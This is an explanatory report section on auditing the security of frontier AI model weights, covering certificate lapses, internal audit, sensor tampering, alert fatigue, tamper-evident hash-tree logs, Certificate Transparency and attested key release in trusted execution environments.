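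When a change triggers a review, customers still need to know what to believe before the auditor arrives. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their conditions fail, and propose that each certificate define in advance which changes require another review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. In aviation, organisations similarly have to seek an amendment to their certificate if a change means they no longer meet its requirements.

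Suppose a certificate depends on a company keeping 12 copies of the weights in two buildings and limiting data leaving each building to 100 megabits per second. On July 3, the company puts a thirteenth copy in a third building. The certificate's public status changes to "under review" the same day. An auditor visits, finds the same controls in the new building and restores the certificate on July 10. With an ordinary yearly report, customers might not have learned of the third building until the following year.

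The difficult part is deciding which changes should suspend a certificate. If a certificate had 50 conditions that each changed once a year, and each change suspended it for a two-day review, it would be suspended for roughly a quarter of the year. Customers would soon ignore the suspensions. If only a confirmed theft could suspend it, the suspension would come too late to be useful. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI, and they caution auditors against overreacting to small changes.

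One solution would be to suspend the certificate only when a change opens a new route to the weights or disables a control on an existing one. The company would report smaller changes but keep its certificate. Software could also trigger the suspension directly from the monitoring data. Otherwise, managers would have to report the changes that would get their certificate suspended, and some would be tempted to call a serious change minor.

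Restoring a certificate needs more care for weights than for most assets. Suppose the second approval was off for ten days and now works again. An auditor can properly restore the part of the certificate on claim (a), but the repair is no evidence for claim (b). The certificate should still state that the lapse occurred and whether the company's records were complete enough to rule out a theft.

### Continuous internal audit

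A developer could also employ its own auditors to test controls all year. Many large companies have an internal audit department, which typically reports to the board so that the managers it examines don't control its findings. At an AI developer, internal auditors could submit a faulty access request every day, look for unlisted copies of the weights every week and talk to engineers as soon as something seemed odd. They would know the company's systems far better than external auditors would. Using them would also avoid the security problem of giving more outsiders access.

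Such a team could greatly improve the company's security. It does less for outsiders, who can't see what the auditors tested or whether a manager persuaded them to drop a finding. The company hires and pays the auditors and can dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own, even if they have some independence from product teams. Self-assessments in American health care and defence suggest that honesty isn't enough either.

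Internal audit becomes more useful to outsiders if an external auditor repeats some of the work. She could pick 25 of the year's internal tests at random, read the original records and rerun the tests where possible. If the internal team also sent her each result on the day of the test, it couldn't later remove an embarrassing one. She could then spend less time on routine testing and more on looking for systems the internal team had overlooked.

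### Systems that nobody monitors

Automated checks can be reliable and still miss a theft, because they cover only the places where somebody installed them. A scan for copies of the weights won't find one on a test server that is missing from its list, and a traffic counter won't register a disk that an employee carries out of the building. When every check passes, the company may be secure, or it may be monitoring only the parts it secured well.

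An auditor can look for missing systems by comparing lists that different teams keep for different reasons. If the finance department paid for 10,000 machines and the security team monitors 9,960, the other 40 need an explanation. Electricity use and cloud bills could be checked in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related technique called compute accounting, which looks for undisclosed activity by tracking how a company uses its computing power. They add that this is technically hard to do well. It would also work better for detecting a hidden training run, which needs many machines for a long time, than for finding an unused copy of the weights on one disk.

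Guarding against physical theft of model weights requires physical checks, such as searching bags, locking server cabinets and counting disks. Some of these checks can produce records that software can compare with work orders. If a disk leaves a cabinet at 2am without a matching work order, the software should alert someone.

### When the company controls the sensors

An outside auditor may receive monitoring results every hour and still have to trust the company to report them accurately. Staff could turn off a sensor, exclude a troublesome system or change a result before sending it. An intruder with enough access could do the same without the company's knowledge.

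The easiest trick to counter is silencing a sensor. Each sensor can send a signal every minute, even if it has nothing to report, so that a missing signal alerts the auditor's office. The auditor can also test the sensors by moving a large dummy file and checking that the transfer shows up in her data. If the company suppressed 20 per cent of large transfers at random, ten such tests would have about an 89 per cent chance of revealing it. This works only if the company can't tell her dummy files from real ones, so she would need someone inside the company to arrange the transfers without warning the security team.

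A stronger remedy is for the auditor to own and run some of the sensors, such as a traffic counter on the network cable leaving the building. The company would have to trust that the auditor's equipment won't give attackers a way in. Tamper-evident logs and remote attestation could reduce how much each side has to trust the other.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

Monitoring raised alerts in both the Target breach and the Hugging Face incident, but Target and OpenAI failed to act on them in time. False alarms make such failures more likely. A traffic alarm that goes off in 99 per cent of thefts, but also in 0.1 per cent of ordinary hours, would give staff about nine false alarms a year. If the chance of a theft that year is 2 per cent, only about one alarm in 440 would be real. Engineers who have dismissed the alarm for years will tend to dismiss the next one too. A company with 50 such alarms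 would get more than one false alarm a day.

Automatic action helps when a mistake does little harm. Software can cut a research cluster's connection for an hour without asking anyone, because that only annoys some researchers. Cutting off paying customers does much more harm, so a person will probably want to decide. Alerts that need such a decision could go to a more senior manager after 15 minutes without an answer and to the outside auditor after an hour.

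The company can also measure how well its staff respond by running realistic drills at random times. If staff answered 18 of 20 drills within 15 minutes, a relying party learns how reliably they respond, which a list of installed alarms doesn't show. To put pressure on providers through their yearly assessments, FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed that assessors treat gaps in a provider's continuous monitoring as high-impact findings.

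### Auditor access as a route for attackers

Every outsider who can see into a developer's systems is another person a thief can bribe, deceive or hack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied this problem for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they identified seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that lasts too long.

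Some outsiders who test models need deep access to do their work, but an auditor of weight security usually needs less. She can check who has permission to read the weights, count the copies and measure outgoing traffic without opening the weights. But she learns where the copies are and which defences have failed, which would be valuable to a spy. With a live feed of failed checks, the spy would even know when to strike.

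The company can limit the feed to whether each condition holds, without naming machines or explaining the fault. The public might see only that a certificate is under review. For quarterly reports, FedRAMP similarly forbids providers from irresponsibly disclosing details that would probably harm the service.

For the auditor's deeper work, Hurel and colleagues build on familiar principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning for an intruder who may already be inside. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors, and that different auditors examine different parts so that fewer people know everything. A more technical approach lets outsiders run tests on protected hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried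 it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and they can go too far. If the company monitors auditors' laptops and chooses which parts each auditor sees, it may learn what they suspect before they finish their tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the auditors' work.

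### Why some matters still need a long review

An auditor has to interview people in different jobs to learn whether engineers feel able to report a mistake, or whether the security chief can delay a product release, because no sensor can measure these things. She also has to read the records of past decisions and compare what managers say with what happened. For example, she might ask about the last five times the security team objected to a release, and check whose view prevailed. Repeating the interviews every week would exhaust the staff and reveal almost nothing new.

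Staff vetting is similar. Software can show that the company has screened all 300 people with access to sensitive systems, but a careful reviewer might read 20 of the files and discover that nobody phoned the referees. A yearly review suits this work because the quality of screening probably changes slowly and the reviewer needs time to judge each file.

A person's circumstances can change between yearly screenings. An administrator who passed his check in January may be deep in debt by March or resign in anger in April. The company can keep the yearly review and add triggers for events like these, so that, for example, his permission to read the weights ends the day he resigns.

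## Records and hardware checks that outsiders can verify

A tamper-evident log lets an outside auditor detect later changes to a company's records, and remote attestation lets the auditor check which software a chip is running. Combined with encryption, these techniques could let outsiders verify much of how a company handles its model weights.

### What a hash does

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to two terabytes of weights, into an output of 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output.

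Suppose a company's records for July 3 include the line "14:02, server 118 received the key to the weights". If the company sends an auditor the hash of that line the same day, it can't rewrite the line later without her noticing. She can wait until October to see the line, then calculate its hash and compare it with the one she received.

A hash hides a log line only if nobody can guess what the line says. A spy who knew the standard wording could hash it with every server number and every minute of the day until one result matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each line before hashing it.

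### Building a tamper-evident log

A hash tree lets the auditor store one hash instead of a separate hash for every entry. The company hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single top hash remains. With eight entries, the tree has four levels.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | H1–8 |
| Groups of four | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
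| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

If someone alters entry 3, its hash H3 changes, and so do H3–4, H1–4 and the top hash. The company signs the top hash and sends it to outsiders at short intervals, perhaps every five minutes.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company sends the auditor the entry and three hashes, H4, H1–2 and H5–8. She hashes the entry herself and combines the result with H4 to get H3–4. She combines that with H1–2 to get H1–4, then combines H1–4 with H5–8 to get a top hash. If it matches the top hash she already holds, the log contains the entry.

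Doubling the number of log entries adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. For 2^20 entries (about a million), the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday and she kept that day's top hash, H1–4. By Tuesday the log has eight entries. The company sends her H5–8, which she combines with the hash she kept. If the result matches Tuesday's top hash, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, shows that this consistency proof needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, plus one, for a log of n entries. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

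The company can still rewrite anything it has added to the log since it last sent out a top hash. If it sent one once a day, a thief who had taken over the log could copy two terabytes in 4.4 hours and delete the evidence before the next hash went out. With a five-minute interval, the thief would have to delete each entry within five minutes.

A dishonest company could also keep two logs, showing one to its auditor and the other to a government. Each log would pass every test if checked alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this, so outsiders have to compare the top hashes they receive.

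Independent computers called witnesses can do the comparing. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new top hash only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. Suppose outsiders accept a top hash only if eight of 15 witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 witness devices. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the devices are less independent than witnesses run by 15 separate organisations.

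### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of this technique protects websites. A browser checks a site's identity using a certificate issued by a certificate authority. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. That case led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. The logs have recorded about 2.56 billion certificates since 2013, according to the project.

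A certificate authority can't easily keep a false certificate out of the logs, because Chrome and Safari require signed promises from at least two logs that they will add it. A log usually has 24 hours to do so. The system lets the website's owner find out about a false certificate, but it doesn't stop anyone from issuing one.

A log of access to model weights would need a rule that nobody can get the key to the weights until the log has recorded that access. A promise to add the entry within 24 hours would be too weak, since a thief could finish copying the weights before then. Newer log designs would suit weights better. In these, according to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, software checks an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is already in the log, rather than a promise to add it.

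Someone also has to check a public log for it to be useful. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare's security team didn't notice the problem until September 3, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

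Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs its own logs and alerts customers to false certificates. Its alert system didn't handle certificates for numerical addresses, and it produced so many alerts that the company hadn't switched it on for all its own domains. Staff also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders about the certificates. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, and Fina said it had issued them for internal testing.

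Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one", because most software that relies on this type of certificate doesn't require logging. An AI developer's log could fail in the same two ways if some routes to the weights don't require an entry, or if the people who receive the entries don't look at them. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says that people who have verified that a log is working correctly often forget to check its entries for signs of wrongdoing.

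### Releasing the key only to approved software

A log is much more useful for protecting weights if nobody can read them without creating an entry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes most of the necessary parts. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. Its design uses confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. With a tamper-evident log added, the procedure would be as follows:

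1. The company encrypts the weights and stores only the encrypted file.
2. A separate key server holds the key.
3. A machine that needs to run the model starts an approved program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory other software on the machine can't read.
4. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the program.
5. The key server checks the statement, adds an entry to the log and sends the key.
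6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and never lets them out in readable form.

A thief now needs both the encrypted file and the key. The key is tiny, so a limit on outgoing data won't slow its theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that a company may store the encrypted file with less protection than the TEE provides, but they warn that a thief could take the file first and wait for a way to decrypt it. If the limit also covers the encrypted file, a thief with the key still has to move two terabytes.

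The company also has to choose where to run the key server. Renting one from its cloud provider is convenient, but anyone who takes over the company's administrator account could edit the release policy and get the key. A server on the company's own machines avoids that problem but is harder to build well. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's report requires the key to stay inside a TEE, which in practice means running the key server inside one.

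None of these arrangements gives an outsider control over the key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of other parties checking the code and running independent key servers. If the company and an auditor each held half of the key, the auditor would have her own record of every release and wouldn't have to rely on the company's. But if her server failed, the company couldn't restart its model.

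### From the chip's key to the verifier's decision

The key server uses remote attestation to verify the system it is communicating with. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each of its recent Blackwell chips at the factory and never exposes the key to software. Outsiders can check the chip's signatures with the matching public key.

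When the machine starts, its hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the lowest-level startup code to the program that will run the model. These hashes are called measurements. The program creates a one-time key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurements and the public key.

The verifier, which may be the key server or a separate service, makes several checks:

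- the signature comes from a genuine chip;
- the measurements match those of the approved software;
- the debugging features, which could expose the memory, are off.

The key server sends the machine the key to the weights only if every check passes. It encrypts that key with the one-time public key, so someone who intercepted the message or replayed an old statement couldn't decrypt it.

AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), but the machine's ordinary processor (CPU) also handles the weights in readable form. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, therefore treats protecting both as essential. NVIDIA's verification service checks a report from the GPU together with measurements from the CPU.

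A matching measurement shows that a particular program is running, but not that the program is safe. To judge its safety, an outsider has to read the source code or trust somebody who has. She also has to know that the measured program came from that code. If the build is reproducible, she can check this by compiling the code herself and seeing whether she gets exactly the same file.

The verifier should accept only chips on a list, not every genuine chip. Otherwise, a thief could buy the right model of server and run the approved program in their own laboratory, where they would have plenty of time to attack the hardware. Attestation doesn't establish where a chip is, so someone still has to visit the building to confirm that the listed machines are there.

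### Deployments so far

Anthropic published its design on June 18, 2025, described the work as early, and said it was working on an implementation. In this design, a small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips, while most other software has no access to them. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has signed. Because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, Anthropic still relied on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates customers' machines.

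The hardware has since become more suitable for large models, which run on many chips at once. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs. Its newer Vera Rubin system extends this to a rack of 72, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. According to the same page, current in November 2026, Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology to protect model weights on business customers' premises, and the speech company Deepgram uses it in a similar way. NVIDIA also expects its chips to help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The page doesn't give the number of machines or the size of the models for any of these companies.

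The Canadian AI developer Cohere offers a product called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel runs the service that checks the attestations, so Cohere isn't vouching for its own machines. But the product's stated goal is to keep customers' questions and answers private. Its protected memory also helps secure the weights, though Cohere could still have copies elsewhere.

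These projects show that the parts work in commercial products. But neither NVIDIA's customer list nor Anthropic's account describes a frontier developer giving outsiders a tamper-evident log of every release of the decryption key for its weights. Without such a log, customers know that the technology is in use but can't check how often the key went to an unapproved program.

### What the combination proves

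Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 machines and restarts each one weekly. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the log would gain about 52,000 entries a year. An auditor's software could check all of them, which avoids the sampling problem that makes a single theft hard to find among 10,000 approvals. If every entry names a listed chip and an approved program, and the witnesses agree on the top hashes, the auditor has excellent evidence that this control worked all year, which supports claim (a) for the key-release system.

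It also supports claim (b), but only for thefts that would have to go through the key server. The log records which machines received the key, but not what happened in their memory afterwards. To conclude that nobody has a copy, an outsider must also rule out several other possibilities.

| What could go wrong | Example | What could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the weights by another route | An unencrypted backup sits on an ordinary server | Searches for copies, and limits on outgoing data |
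| A copy is older than the system | A researcher left one on a test server in January, and encryption began in July | Destroying readable copies, with an outside witness |
| An authorised insider misuses his position | An administrator changes the rules so that his own program gets the key | Two-person approval for rule changes, with each change in the log |
| The approved program has a flaw | An attacker sends input that makes it leak the weights | Outside code review, and removing old versions from the approved list |
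| The hardware fails to protect its secrets | An attacker extracts a chip's signing key and forges statements | Physical guards, updates and replacement of affected chips |

The second row is particularly hard to settle because training usually happens before this protection begins. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the finished weights then exist in readable form outside the TEE. They suggest either training inside a TEE or hardening the training machines and destroying the readable weights immediately after training. An auditor could watch a company wipe a disk but couldn't establish that no other disk held a copy.

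Old software is also easy to miss. If engineers fix a flaw in the approved program but forget to withdraw the old version's permission, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw. Every check still passes, and the log records a valid release. An auditor should therefore ask what is on the approved list and when the company last removed a version from it.

The mathematics of the log is far more reliable than the assumptions around it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sceptic gives each of the five problems in the table a 5 per cent chance of occurring in a year and treats them as independent. The chance of avoiding all five is then 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. Sending top hashes every second instead of every five minutes would barely change that figure, but a thorough search for old copies might change it more.

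### How far to trust the hardware

Attestation at least partly replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. An attacker who stole or extracted the manufacturer's signing keys could forge statements that pass every check, and the log would record them like any others.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published weaknesses in several manufacturers' trusted hardware. Intel and AMD responded to some of the findings by saying that their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attacks, as well as side channels (information leaked through a chip's behaviour, such as its timing), flaws in the program that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key-release system.

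These exclusions are reasonable for a hospital that wants to stop its cloud provider's staff from reading patient records, but they matter much more for weights, because a foreign intelligence service may well be able to bribe a data centre technician. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's report recommends TEEs that resist physical attacks. A developer whose hardware lacks that protection has to use guards, cameras and locked cabinets instead, and an outsider can't check those by reading a log.

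The choice of chip manufacturer would also matter if states promised each other to keep their most dangerous models' weights secure. A government might not accept statements signed by chips that a company in the other country designed, because someone there could have kept a copy of the signing keys. It might ask for chips from more than one maker, or for its own inspectors at the site. Hardware checks this strong belong to AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible for now.

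### Cost, readiness and human inspection

| Measure | Main cost | Readiness | What people still have to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log of key releases | Software, and staff to read the alerts | The method is mature for website certificates | Whether every route to the weights creates an entry |
| Attested key release for models in use | Some computing speed, and a carefully built key server | Commercial products exist, and Anthropic called its own work early in June 2025 | The approved code, the people who can change the rules, and the machines |
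| The same protection during training | Probably more engineering, since training software changes often | NVIDIA advertises it, but the customers it names mainly run finished models | Readable copies left over from before or during training |

The log is the cheapest of these. At 52,000 entries a year, it would take about 20 years to reach a million, and an inclusion proof would still be smaller than a short email. A developer could start one now for its existing approval system, without waiting for new chips. The entries would be less trustworthy than attested ones, because staff or an intruder could enter false information, but nobody could rewrite them before an audit without detection.

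Confidential computing uses some of a machine's capacity. NVIDIA claims that its chips keep up to 98 per cent of their normal performance. In that best case, a developer that needed 10,000 chips for its customers would need about 204 more, and at 90 per cent it would need about 1,100 more. Neither number seems prohibitive for a company that already spends heavily on computing, though engineers who can build a sound key server may be harder to find than the chips.

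Once a log covered the routine releases, an auditor could read the code that handles the weights and interview the people who can change the release rules, instead of checking signatures on 25 approvals. She could also arrive without notice, pick ten machines from the list of approved chips and ask to see them. While there, she could look for machines that were not on the list and disks that nobody could explain.
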